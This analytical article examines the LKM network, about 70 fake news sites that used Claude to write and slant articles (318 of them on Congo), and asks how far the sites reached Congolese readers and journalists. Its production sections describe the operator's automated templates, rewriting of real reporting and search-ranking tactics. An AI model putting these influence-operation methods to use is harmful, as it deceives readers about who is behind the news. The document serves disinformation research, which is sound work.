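# Congolese journalists and the AI-written fake news network that Anthropic exposed in 2026

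## The fake news network and the Congolese conflict it wrote about

The LKM network was a group of about 70 websites that looked like independent news outlets but had no newsrooms. Their operator filled them with articles that the AI model Claude had written or rewritten, and spread the articles through linked accounts on the social network X. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, traced the sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and banned the agency (Anthropic, 2026). The sites covered politics on six continents and carried 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

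Anthropic made the case public on 10 September 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report on several kinds of abuse, from cyberattacks to fraud. Congo was easy to overlook in a report of that length, and Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), a summary from the news agency AFP, began with spyware in Mali. Nearly six weeks later, on 19 October, the international citizen-media site Global Voices ran an article by Jean Sovon on the Congolese side of the story. According to its French headline, reprinted in Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA* (2026), journalists in the DRC had never known of the operation. The Congolese material was a small part of a much larger operation, but it dealt with one of the biggest news stories in the country.

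### The war in eastern Congo

Eastern Congo has seen decades of fighting, and more than 100 armed groups operate there, according to ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch of 4 December. The most powerful is M23, a rebel movement backed by Rwanda. In 2025 M23 seized the east's key cities in an unprecedented advance, entering Bukavu, the region's second-largest city, in February. M23 belongs to a wider coalition whose name has changed. In August 2026 M23 was negotiating as the leading force in the Congo River Alliance, and by December the Associated Press placed it in the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation, under the former Congolese president Joseph Kabila.

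UN experts have gathered evidence that Rwanda backs the M23 rebels, which Rwanda denies. In one report, cited by the investigative journalists of Forbidden Stories, the experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were on Congolese soil and in effective control of M23's operations. That estimate predates the 2025 offensive, so it is a poor guide to current numbers. Rwanda says it is protecting itself from Hutu militias in Congo, whose members include alleged perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, and accuses Congo of sheltering them. The Congolese government says Rwanda is waging war on it through the rebels and profiting from the minerals in the territory they occupy. An article can favour one of these accounts without stating anything false.

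Minerals are also part of the diplomacy, so an article praising a mineral deal is political in Congo even if it reads like business news. On 4 December 2025 President Trump hosted the Congolese and Rwandan presidents in Washington for the signing of a peace accord. It called for an immediate and unconditional end to state support for armed groups, and for the two countries to respect each other's territory. It also required a separate economic agreement, which gave American companies access to Congo's critical minerals. The United States is looking for supplies that do not depend on China. The Congolese analyst Christian Moleka told the Associated Press that the economic part had done better than the peace. Onesphore Sematumba, who studies Congo for the International Crisis Group, was harsher, saying the Americans had imposed the text on parties who did not believe in it.

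Qatar led a separate deal that committed the government and the rebels to a ceasefire. In August 2026 the two sides met in Switzerland for five days and agreed on a roadmap for further negotiations. allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree On Roadmap for Peace* (2026), a report from the French broadcaster RFI, described cautious concessions that had not ended the fighting. Al Jazeera's *DRC, M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Talks Roadmap* (2026) reported that the conflict has displaced an estimated 5.3 million people. The roadmap has not stopped the war either. In early December the rebels took the town of Luvungi in South Kivu province and advanced towards the city of Uvira, and at least 6,000 people fled to Burundi, ABC News reported.

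The LKM network's operator set up the sites in mid-2025, a few months after the fall of Bukavu and a few months before the ceremony in Washington. The terms of peace and the future of the minerals were both under negotiation at the time.

### How the network made its articles

Anthropic classes the network as an influence operation, meaning an organised effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The operator registered the domain names from France within ten weeks and ran all the sites on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, roughly one software installation serving 70 addresses. Each site looked to visitors like a separate local newspaper with its own staff, but the articles carried the names of invented journalists.

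Each of these fake outlets had a matching account on X. Another 250-plus fake accounts, which posed as ordinary people, commented on the content and shared it. The operator created most of these in June and July 2025, at the same time as the websites, and gave many of them AI-generated profile photos.

Claude wrote original articles for the outlets and rewrote real journalists' articles to give each a political slant that suited a particular national audience. Anthropic found a few recurring methods of slanting. The operator sometimes turned one source story into two articles with opposite ideological slants for different readers, sometimes added political content to a story that had none, and sometimes moved a story to a region it had nothing to do with, without the context that had explained it at home.

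Anthropic does not break the total down into original and rewritten pieces, though the two pose different problems for anyone trying to catch them. A reporter can test the claims in an invented story and find them false. A rewritten story takes its names, dates and quotations from honest reporting, so many of them may be correct, even though its byline, newspaper and apparent purpose are false. A fact-checker could go through such an article line by line and find few errors.

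Production was simple and almost entirely automatic. All the prompts required an answer in the same fixed structure in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. A program can read such an answer and put each part in the right place on a web page, so nobody has to copy, paste or even look at the text. The article itself had to be formatted in HTML, the code that browsers display. The prompts also set exact character limits, presumably so that every text would fit the same page design, and required three or four links per article to other pages on the same site.

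Anthropic concludes that the operator designed the articles to raise the sites' authority in search rankings. The internal links fit this purpose, because search engines follow them to discover a site's pages and judge which ones matter. A site that ranks well reaches people who have never heard of its X account. Good rankings are also worth money apart from politics, since improving them is ordinary business for a digital advertising agency. A good part of the network's output may therefore have been filler meant to make the sites look substantial, with political commissions making up a smaller part, but Anthropic's account does not settle this.

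Anthropic revised its usage policy in October. Southern (2026), in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, noted that the policy now explicitly mentions seeding search results and AI answers with misleading content, and that automated publishing is no longer on the company's list of high-risk uses. The revision focuses on deception, so the LKM sites would violate the policy because of their fake newsrooms rather than automated posting, which many legitimate publishers also use.

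The network did not need the strongest AI available. According to Anthropic, the misuse cases in its report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude, and only one, which concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. Rewriting a news story in a given tone and format was easy for a language model, and had been for some years.

### Size and political line

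Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages across 70 sites, an average of about 127 per site. It does not say when publication stopped, but its report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If the sites started around July 2025 and kept publishing until the ban, the whole network published roughly 20 to 60 articles a day. That is less than one per site, which is little for a real newspaper, so the network's volume came from its large number of sites.

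Anthropic reports that the network took different sides depending on "whoever was paying at the time". It says the operation particularly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the DRC, four countries with very different political systems. It calls the business model "influence-as-a-service", in which a private company sells the manipulation of opinion to clients.

Because the network was so broad, its exposure became a different story in each place. In Brazil, *Manipulação política antes das eleições?* (Batista, 2026) presented the 70 sites and 8,913 articles as a question about political manipulation ahead of the country's elections. Sovon's article for Global Voices presented the same material as a Congolese matter. Both accounts fairly describe part of the network.

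Anthropic linked another commercial operation in its report, a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform had about a thousand fake X accounts, a single fake news site and a system for targeting voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The LKM network was spread more widely, with many sites and languages, but as far as Anthropic describes it, it had no comparable system for targeting particular voters anywhere.

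### The articles on Congo

The 318 Congolese articles were spread across the network's sites. According to Anthropic, they typically supported the Congolese government's position, and they focused on regional mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic saw signs of coordination in a batch of almost identical articles on this conflict, which several sites published within minutes of each other on 11 September 2025.

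The network typically favoured one party in its coverage of the Congolese conflict, though Anthropic does not say how many articles were exceptions. On other subjects, it argued both sides. An operator who only wanted traffic from readers interested in the war would have had little reason to keep favouring one party, so the consistency fits Anthropic's suspicion that somebody with a stake in the conflict was a customer.

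Anthropic speaks of "a heavy focus" on the DRC. The arithmetic is less impressive:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congo's share of all articles | 318 ÷ 8,913 | about 3.6% |
| Congo articles per site, on average | 318 ÷ 70 | 4 to 5 |
| All articles per site, on average | 8,913 ÷ 70 | about 127 |

Fewer than 4 of every 100 articles were about Congo. Under the same assumptions about dates as before, the whole network would have published between 5 and 15 articles a week on Congo if it published at an even pace.

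One way to make sense of Anthropic's phrase is to compare Congo's coverage with an equal share. If the operator had divided the articles equally among the world's 195 or so countries, each would have received about 46, and Congo received seven times that. The comparison is rough, because no publisher covers every country equally and wars attract coverage. But a country with Congo's standing in the international press would not normally get that much coverage from sites that also wrote about the United States, Brazil and France.

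The average per site is probably misleading too. The network had a news page specifically for the DRC. If that page carried a typical site's 127 articles, all about Congo, the other 69 sites would have averaged fewer than three articles about Congo each. Anthropic does not publish the distribution, so this is only an illustration, but some concentration seems likelier than an even spread. In that case, a reader could have found one outlet full of Congolese news and many others that hardly mentioned Congo.

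Anthropic's case for a heavy focus on Congo rests partly on the first few weeks, when most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to the DRC. Congo may have been the first big job, and the other subjects may have come later. It seems accurate to call Congo one of the network's main political subjects, but not to call the network a Congolese operation. The summary that Tolerance.ca reprinted is easy to misread on this point because it mentions the 70 sites and the 318 articles but leaves out the other 8,595 articles.

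### The ban, the attribution and the missing customer

Anthropic says it found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. It banned the account and the organisation behind it, built new methods to detect similar behaviour, and published a sample of the site addresses and X accounts so that other companies could act on them.

Anthropic also says that it disrupted the operation early. This is true of the content's spread, since Anthropic found no evidence that it had gone beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It is less clear that the disruption came early in time. If the ban fell within the period the report covers, then at the very least the sites had been running for about five months and nearly three months had passed since the suspicious articles of September 2025. The sites could have been running for close to a year. A ban also has a limited effect, because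 Anthropic can only close accounts on its own service. It cannot take down a website or an X profile, and an operator with a working system could connect it to another company's model.

Anthropic is the only source for the identification of LKM Company. The technical evidence is fairly clear, since the sites shared infrastructure and a shared deployment identifier tied them to a single Claude account. But Anthropic does not explain how it linked that account to the company. It may well have used registration or payment details, which an AI company would hold and would have good reasons not to publish, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the link. In the same report's case on a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic credits the organisations INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner with the original tip and with independently confirming who was involved. It mentions no such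 confirmation for LKM.

The press has mostly repeated the attribution. RFI's account, which PressAfrik republished in Senegal as *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, reports that Anthropic attributes the operation to the French agency and that the agency's clients remain unidentified. No public reply from LKM Company had surfaced by early December 2026. That silence is weak evidence of anything, since a small agency may have decided that answering would draw more attention than the report had.

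The largest gap in the report is who paid for the Congolese articles. Anthropic found signs that the content "might" have served at least one paying client with an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who any such client was. This is slightly at odds with its more confident statement that the network changed its politics according to who was paying. If Anthropic cannot identify the customers, that claim looks like a reasonable inference from the pattern of the articles and from LKM's line of business. The report does not show a contract or a payment.

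Anthropic reports that it found no evidence that any government directed the network, although the Congolese government is the obvious suspect because the articles favoured it. Anthropic repeats this finding right after noting that an X account presenting itself as a "digital army" of Congolese civilians followed several of the network's accounts. Following an account is easy and does not amount to running it, so this is weak evidence of government direction. The finding is limited because Anthropic can see what a user typed into Claude and how Claude replied, but would not normally see an agreement between an agency and its client. It would be even less likely to see an arrangement in which the client was acting for someone else.

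The articles give little indication of who, if anyone, paid for them. A wealthy supporter of the government, a company hoping to gain from a mineral deal, or an official acting without instructions would have had a motive. Anthropic's "might" also leaves open the possibility that there was no customer for Congo, and that the agency picked a subject that drew attention and took the side it expected its audience to prefer.

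## What Global Voices reported about Congolese journalists

According to the French headline of Jean Sovon's article, journalists in the DRC had never known of the operation that Anthropic revealed. Tolerance.ca reprinted the headline with a one-sentence summary, according to which the network's Congolese articles covered the conflict in the east, relations with Rwanda and contested mineral resources. The headline's claim is surprising because a political reporter in Congo can hardly avoid these subjects in an ordinary week.

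Global Voices also ran an English version, "Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed", on Advox, its section on freedom of expression online. The English version credits a translator, so Sovon presumably wrote in French. Earlier, in October 2025, he wrote for Global Voices about how encryption protects journalists and human rights defenders in West Africa.

Other coverage of Anthropic's report focused on how spies, criminals and propagandists had used Claude. In Mexico, Rojas (2026) put espionage and weapons in the headline of *Anthropic revela el uso de Claude en espionaje y fabricación de armas* and the French agency's fake articles below it. Sovon's headline is instead about the people whose work might have led them to notice the network.

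The headline and summary include no names of journalists or newsrooms and no number of interviews. They support a general claim about journalists in Congo. The strength of that claim depends on what "known" means and how many journalists it covers.

### What the journalists had not known

Journalists who had never come across any of the 70 sites would not have known about the operation, and even those who had read dozens of the articles could have missed it if they took the sites for small newspapers. By October 2026, a journalist could also have been unaware of it because they had not heard of Anthropic's report.

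If journalists never saw the sites, the network may have had hardly any Congolese readers. If they saw the sites and believed them, the disguise fooled professionals and probably other readers too. If they only missed the report, the problem was how the news spread in September and October 2026, and we can't tell from that whether they could have spotted the network a year earlier.

According to the headline in both languages, the journalists had not known about the *operation* behind the sites. The French verb is in the pluperfect (*n'avaient jamais eu connaissance*), which places their ignorance before Anthropic's disclosure. So the headline supports a fairly modest reading, that journalists in the DRC did not know an organised operation existed until Anthropic reported it. That would be true whether they had never seen one of the sites or read one every day.

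The headline does not support the idea that Congolese journalists were unaware of Anthropic's report. French-language coverage that mentioned their country was available well before Sovon's article. *L'IA Claude d'Anthropic détournée pour des opérations d'influence dans cinq pays africains* (Bella, 2026), published on 13 September, listed the DRC first among the African countries named in the report. The RFI account on PressAfrik also named the DRC. Individual journalists may well have missed both articles.

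An earlier Congolese case involved an online network that supported Dan Gertler, an Israeli mining billionaire under American sanctions. The campaign group Global Witness described the network in November 2025. In July 2025, according to allAfrica's *Network of Bot-Like Accounts Supporting Sanctioned Mining Billionaire* (2025), ten or more news sites in Congo and dozens of users on X spread misleading claims about the outcome of an arbitration in Israel. They presented it as proof that Gertler was innocent of any corruption in Congo. Accounts that behaved like bots then pushed these claims further and cited the coverage as a reason to lift the sanctions.

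Someone at each of the 10 websites that published the claims must have handled them, but an editor there could truthfully have said that he knew of no network of bot-like accounts. A colleague who had never seen the claims would have given the same answer. The number of websites does not show whether editors were fooled by the story or were happy to run it, but in either case they could have been unaware of the campaign behind it.

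### Low reach or failed detection

The journalists may have been unaware of the sites because they hardly reached Congo, or because newsrooms there saw them but could not tell them from real newspapers. The difference matters to donors and editors because training in detection would address the second problem but would have made little difference in the first case.

Unawareness alone cannot decide between them, because both explanations predict it. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is likelier under that one. In the usual notation:

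odds after the evidence = odds before × P(unaware | low reach) ÷ P(unaware | failed detection)

Nearly every journalist would be unaware of the operation if the sites hardly reached Congo, or if the sites were popular but no newsroom could recognise them. Because widespread unawareness is about equally likely in both cases, finding it barely changes the odds of one against the other.

As an invented example, suppose 99% of journalists would be unaware under low reach and 95% under failed detection, since a few would have become suspicious of a site they kept seeing. If ten independently chosen journalists were all unaware, that result would be (0.99 ÷ 0.95)^10, or about 1.5, times as likely under low reach as under failed detection. Someone who started at even odds would then be only about 60% confident in low reach.

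An interviewer could distinguish low reach from failed detection far better by showing each journalist the site addresses that Anthropic published and asking whether they had ever seen any of them. Suppose 99% would answer no under low reach, but only 70% under failed detection. Ten answers of no would then favour low reach by about 32 to 1, and a single yes would favour failed detection by 30 to 1. Real answers would be less decisive, because few people remember a website they glanced at a year ago. Searching a newsroom's archive for links to the sites would not depend on memory.

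There is some reason to take low reach seriously apart from the testimony. Anthropic saw no sign of the content spreading outside the network, and fact-checkers are unlikely to notice material that does not spread. A July 2026 check by the UN-backed Congolese station Radio Okapi illustrates this. *Une opération policière RSA, présentée à tort comme un massacre de militaires* (2026) dealt with a video that people had been sharing widely on WhatsApp since 7 July as footage of a massacre of newly trained Congolese soldiers who had fled operations against M23. The station used a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, to establish that the video came from Gauteng province in South Africa. It published the result 16 days after the video began to circulate.

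That work was competent, and it began with a video that had already spread widely on WhatsApp. A fact-checker who works this way would have no reason to examine an article that a handful of people had read on an obscure website. If the LKM sites were that obscure, it was sensible for Congolese fact-checkers not to spend time writing about them.

However, there is good evidence that invented journalists can circulate easily. *Umbrae Ex Machina*, by the network-analysis company Graphika, identified 138 websites and 113 Facebook accounts that had published or quoted at least one "ghost reporter" or fake expert. It counted 658 web addresses with such material, including social media posts, and found the same ghost reporters in English- and French-language outlets. Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned influence operation, had used some of them to plant false stories about Ukraine. The operators of some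 of the 138 websites may have been complicit rather than deceived. But only someone who compares many outlets can see that bylines are being reused, and an editor looking at one article has no particular reason to do that.

The LKM network also targeted Brazil and France, but Anthropic's own investigators were the ones who found it. Brazilian fact-checkers can trace a network when it spreads a hoax about their president. The Advox page that lists Sovon's article also lists one by the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, about how an extremist network spread a hoax on X linking President Lula to child abuse. If Brazilian and French journalists missed the LKM network too, their Congolese colleagues' unawareness of it is poor evidence of a specifically Congolese weakness.

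The two explanations can also both be true. The sites may have had so few visitors in Congo that nobody noticed them, and newsrooms might have missed them even if they had become popular. Proof that few people in Congo visited the sites would therefore show that Congolese journalists hadn't overlooked anything important, but not that they could have caught a more successful network.

### How many journalists the claim can cover

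The French headline uses the phrase *les journalistes de la RDC* ("the journalists of the DRC"), which could mean the whole profession or only the journalists in Sovon's article. No reporter could ask every journalist in the country, so a claim about the whole profession would have to rely on a sample, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose a share *p* of all Congolese journalists had known about the network. A journalist picked at random would then have been unaware with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* journalists picked at random would all have been unaware with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% standard rules out any value of *p* that gives this result a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest share that could still have known:

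*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Journalists asked, none of whom knew | Share of all journalists who could still have known |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true share could be zero in every row. Still, the result from five interviews is consistent with nearly half the profession having known. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 random interviews, all with the same answer, and news articles rarely include close to that many.

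The share of journalists who knew about the network may not be the most important figure, because one who had spotted it could have warned all the others. If one in every hundred had known, ten random interviews would still miss all of them about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Those who knew would probably be fact-checkers or investigative reporters, so asking half a dozen well-placed specialists would be a better way to learn whether anyone in Congolese journalism had noticed than asking fifty reporters at random.

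Interviewees in a news article are not a random sample, and the bias could go in either direction. A writer with Sovon's interests may well know people who work on disinformation. Their ignorance would be stronger evidence than the formula assumes, because they were more likely than most to have noticed. On the other hand, a writer who already has a story about unawareness may stop looking once a few people confirm it. Colleagues also tend to know the same things. If ten interviewees came from two newsrooms and everyone in each newsroom shared what they knew, the sample would be equivalent to about two independent interviews, and the upper limit would rise from 26% to 78%.

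The journalists closest to the war can be the hardest to contact, which adds another bias. CPJ's *DRC shutdown of internet, mobile networks in east extends* (2026) reports that in August 2026, mobile and internet services had been down for more than a month in Fizi, a territory of South Kivu. During those weeks, a reporter there could not have opened the network's sites or easily answered a message about them. The shutdown came too late to explain why nobody noticed the sites in 2025, but any phone or online survey during such a shutdown would leave out some of the people who know the conflict best.

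Published work would test the wider claim better than a few more interviews, because a journalist who had uncovered the network before September 2026 would have had good reason to publish the story. An earlier report in the Congolese press would refute the headline. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because a journalist in a country at war may have reasons not to publish a story about pro-government propaganda.

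## How far the sites reached Congolese readers

Anthropic found hardly any sign that real people, in Congo or elsewhere, read or shared the LKM network's articles. But Anthropic says its own view of an influence operation ends once the content goes live, after which it depends on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports. These sources can reveal readers who react in public, but most people who read a news article don't.

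### From a fake site to a possible reader

LKM articles appeared on unknown websites, so readers in Kinshasa or Bukavu could find them only through high-ranking search results, posts on X, or links that other people shared.

Search traffic is the hardest to judge. The operator designed the articles to rank well, but someone who finds an article through Google, reads it and closes the page leaves nothing that an outside investigator can count. The operator may have had visitor statistics, but Anthropic publishes none. New websites usually struggle to outrank established ones on a big story such as the war in eastern Congo, which Radio Okapi, RFI and the international news agencies all cover. An LKM site would have had a better chance with a narrow search, such as the name of a small mining project that few others had written about. The sites quite possibly had some unseen search traffic, which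 is the main reason not to put their readership at zero.

The operator controlled more of the process on X. It changed the tone of the near-identical articles of 11 September 2025 to suit each regional audience and spread the links through numerous X accounts at the same time. When the commenting accounts shared and replied to a post, a stranger who came across it would have seen what looked like a discussion among ordinary people, and X may have recommended the post more because of the activity. But the accounts could have done all this without any outsider noticing.

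An article needed real users to share it to reach more readers. Anthropic reports that most of the content it identified "generated little observable engagement from real audiences". There may be exceptions, some of them Congolese, but public sharing is the easiest kind of reach for an investigator to find, and Anthropic was looking for it.

A Congolese news outlet could also have picked up an article and brought it to readers who trusted the outlet. Anthropic mentions no such case. A reprint on a news website would be fairly easy to find by searching for the text, so the lack of any known example is some evidence that there were none.

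It carries much less weight for WhatsApp, where groups are private and investigators cannot search them. Internews' *Social media and mis/disinformation in electoral context in the DRC* (2024), a study of false information around the last elections, found that people took the material they shared equally from official and informal sources, so a link to an unfamiliar website would hardly have stood out. In North Kivu, one of the provinces at the centre of the war, Internews also found people using the fear and insecurity there to spread false information about presidential candidates, so there was a demand for slanted stories on this subject.

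However, the study's French edition, *Médias sociaux et més/désinformation dans le contexte électoral en RDC* (N'sana and Ligodi 2024), reports that some WhatsApp groups of journalists and community leaders deliberately share unverified information in order to fact-check it. An LKM article that spread widely on WhatsApp would have had a fair chance of reaching one of these groups. If only a few relatives shared an article, it would have had little chance of being checked this way, and outsiders, including Anthropic, would probably not know about it.

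### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo started from the problem that outsiders can rarely tell whether an operation has changed anyone's mind, since they often don't know what it was meant to achieve. In 2016, for instance, Russian trolls covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Whether the trolls would have considered that a success depends on what they wanted.

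Nimmo therefore set aside changes of opinion and looked at how far a message spreads, which researchers can observe. The place where an operation first plants its content is the "insertion point". A "breakout" happens when the message spreads organically from there into a new community, for example when a genuine activist reposts a troll's meme. The six categories run from no breakout at all to consequences in the real world:

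| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content | An Iranian operation's false story about the Qatar World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
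| Five | A celebrity, politician or other major influencer amplifies it | WikiLeaks' offer in 2016 to host emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic Party |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair after the release of those emails |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and the same operation can later move to a higher or lower category. The category also measures only potential impact. For example, a politician may repeat a false story in a debate without convincing anyone.

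Anthropic put the LKM network in Category Two because the articles circulated only on sites and X accounts that the operator ran, and it saw no sign that outsiders had spread them further. This is the "several platforms without breakout" version of the category. The closest precedent in Nimmo's paper is Spamouflage Dragon, which had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter but drew reactions only from other members of the network.

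The LKM network was rated Category Two, but it may not have had more readers than a Category One network. Anthropic gave the Category One rating to an operation in Kenya that produced political tweets in batches of 50, because the activity stayed on one platform. The LKM network had websites as well as X accounts, which was enough on its own to place it in Category Two.

Comparisons with the other cases in Anthropic's report also need care. Anthropic gave Category Three to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh whose videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience beyond the accounts that posted them. By Nimmo's definition, that looks more like Category Two. The LKM rating follows his definition closely, so if either rating is wrong, it is probably the Bangladeshi one.

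More fundamentally, the scale may not suit this kind of business. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that do not. An advertising agency can make money from a site that ranks well in searches, or from showing a client a folder of favourable articles, even if hardly anyone reads them. Category Two therefore fairly describes how far the articles spread, but it is a poor guide to whether the agency's customers were satisfied.

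### Why the Congo page looked popular

One of Anthropic's findings seems to contradict all this. In the network's first few weeks, its DRC news page was the most shared and most popular account in the operation. Taken alone, that suggests Congolese readers had found the page and liked it.

But in those same weeks, most of the network's fake followers had ties to the DRC. X counts fake followers and shares the same way as real ones, so the operator could make an account look popular by having its other accounts follow it.

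The 250 commenting accounts could easily have produced the pattern that Anthropic saw without any real readers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of them followed the Congo page and 30 followed each of the other outlets. The Congo page would have had more than six times as many followers as any other. If each of the 200 accounts shared one of its posts a day, it would have collected 1,400 shares a week.

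Anthropic also compared the Congo page's popularity only with that of the network's other accounts, which had little real engagement, so the page could have come first with very modest numbers. Anthropic does not give the page's follower count, which would help show where the followers came from. The network's outlet accounts and known commenting accounts total about 320, so they could have supplied all the followers if the page had a few hundred. If it had 5,000, most must have come from elsewhere, either as real readers or as followers bought from another supplier.

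A persona with ties to the DRC doesn't have to be run from there either, since someone in an office in France can give a fake account a Congolese name and flag. The personas are good evidence of which audience the operator wanted to imitate or attract in mid-2025, but they do little to show that this audience existed.

The operator had at least two reasons to inflate the numbers. A few hundred followers make an account look more like a newspaper's, so real visitors are more likely to take it seriously. Firms in this trade also sell apparent popularity, and a paying client may want to see figures. In the Malaysian case from the same report, the platform let its user set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards showed totals in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify.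 There is no evidence that LKM Company showed its clients anything similar.

The self-described Congolese "digital army" that followed several of the network's accounts may be the closest thing to a known Congolese reader. If real government supporters ran it, at least a few people outside the operation had found the sites, though they already agreed with the articles. If the account was also fake, it only added to the false followers. In either case, a breakout in Nimmo's sense would require the account to repeat the network's message to a new audience, and Anthropic does not report that it did.

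### Where Congolese people get their news

The network used websites and X, which poorly matched how most people in Congo follow the news. Radio is still the most widely used news medium in Africa, according to Afrobarometer's *La manière dont les Africains s'informent évolue* (2026), which draws on surveys in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Afrobarometer suggests that radio leads because people in all social and economic groups can access it. Its audience is steadily shrinking, though, and digital media seem to be replacing it for some people.

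The best recent figures for Congo come from Fondation Hirondelle (2025), a Swiss organisation that supports independent media. Radio Okapi reaches 12% of the population every day. The foundation's own production studio in the country reached 2.5% a week in a November 2024 survey, or around 1.5 million people, about 405,000 of them in the east. Since 1.5 million is 2.5% of 60 million, Radio Okapi would have about 7 million listeners a day if its 12% refers to the same population.

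The studio also has 60,000 followers on social media, mainly on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, or about one for every 25 weekly radio listeners. An unknown website that relied on X was unlikely to do better online than a real news organisation with partner stations all over the country.

Language was probably another obstacle. Fondation Hirondelle says the studio broadcasts in French, Lingala, Kikongo, Tshiluba and Swahili. French is the official language and the usual language of the Congolese press, but many people are more comfortable in one of the other four. Anthropic counted about 20 languages across the LKM network but did not say which ones the Congolese articles used. If they were mostly in French, they suited educated city dwellers, officials and the diaspora much better than villagers in South Kivu. People who cannot read could not have used the articles in any language.

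Most Congolese people are not online. According to the World Bank's *Internet users for the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 30.5% used the internet in 2023. Quenum (2026), in *DRC Moves to Reinforce Online Regulation Amid Rapid Internet Growth*, cited estimates from the research service DataReportal that the country had 34.7 million internet users in early 2026, up 64% since 2021, and 10.4 million social media users. Those figures are equivalent to 31% and 9% of a population of about 113 million.

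City dwellers are much better connected. In the 2025 edition of Africascope, a media survey of large cities, 59% of Congolese respondents used the internet, up from 46% two years earlier, according to Adweknow's *Exclusive Africascope 2025 results*. Across the eight countries in the survey, WhatsApp was the leading social network with 92% of users, and Facebook came second everywhere except Senegal and Mali. TikTok grew by 27 percentage points in two years, while Facebook declined slightly. Adweknow presents these social network figures as shares of the whole urban population, but they are probably shares of internet users, because only 64% of the people surveyed were online.

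X is smaller than any of these platforms. About 10.4 million Congolese, or 9% of the population, use social media, which sets a rough upper limit on X's audience inside the country. It is uncertain how many of them have an X account. Its users may matter more than their number suggests, since politicians, activists, diplomats and journalists use X to follow and argue with each other. If the network was after that audience, X was a sensible choice. That audience was also the most likely to include the journalists who, according to Global Voices, had never known of the operation.

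The Congolese authorities restricted X in early 2025, too early to explain the network's low reach. In *Democratic Republic of Congo blocked Twitter/X and TikTok*, Xynou and Yachmeneva analysed tests that volunteers ran for OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. They found signs of blocking on all three internet providers they examined, strongest from 3 to 11 February 2025, just after M23 had taken Goma. The interior minister gave "technical reasons" and promised that the networks would soon be back, the Congolese site infos.cd reported at the time. Internet Society's *Service blocking in DRC January 2025* records that the block ended after nine days, so X was available again months before the operator registered the first LKM domain.

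Since then the authorities have worried more about TikTok. Radio Okapi's *Faut-il fermer ou restreindre l’accès à TikTok en RDC ?* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the head of the media regulator, the CSAC, was considering closing the app in Congo after it had not blocked more than 2,000 accounts as he requested. The regulator's December warning, described in *Le CSAC met en garde contre des comptes TikTok accusés de désinformation*, also concerned TikTok. The LKM network, as Anthropic describes it, did not use TikTok, Facebook or WhatsApp.

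Propaganda can still reach ordinary people in central Africa by radio. In the Central African Republic, which borders Congo, the Russian operation in Anthropic's report broadcast its material daily on Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in Bangui, and local news outlets also carried it. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four. Across all its cases, Anthropic found that content reached real audiences most widely where state media outlets distributed it through FM, satellite and shortwave radio, and television.

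### The Gertler campaign and its Congolese outlets

In July 2025, while the LKM operator was still setting up its accounts, the online campaign supporting Dan Gertler took a much more direct route to Congolese readers, with its claims appearing on news websites they already knew. The United States had sanctioned Gertler in 2017 over mining and oil deals in the DRC that it called opaque and corrupt. Global Witness gave its findings on the campaign to the British news site openDemocracy, which published them as *‘Bots’ spread disinformation campaign over sanctioned mining tycoon*.

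The campaign began with a private dispute. In April 2024 an Israeli arbitrator ordered Gertler to pay two former investors $85 million plus interest and some assets. More than a year later, Bloomberg reported on the decision and on Gertler's testimony about payments to a close aide of Joseph Kabila, who was president at the time. On the day of the Bloomberg article, the Congolese sites AfricaNewsRDC and Scoop RDC published reports saying that the arbitration had completely exonerated Gertler. The reports were identical except for the opening paragraph, and each site credited its own editorial staff. A third site, Ouragan.cd, ran the same text the next morning, and ten similar articles appeared within the week.

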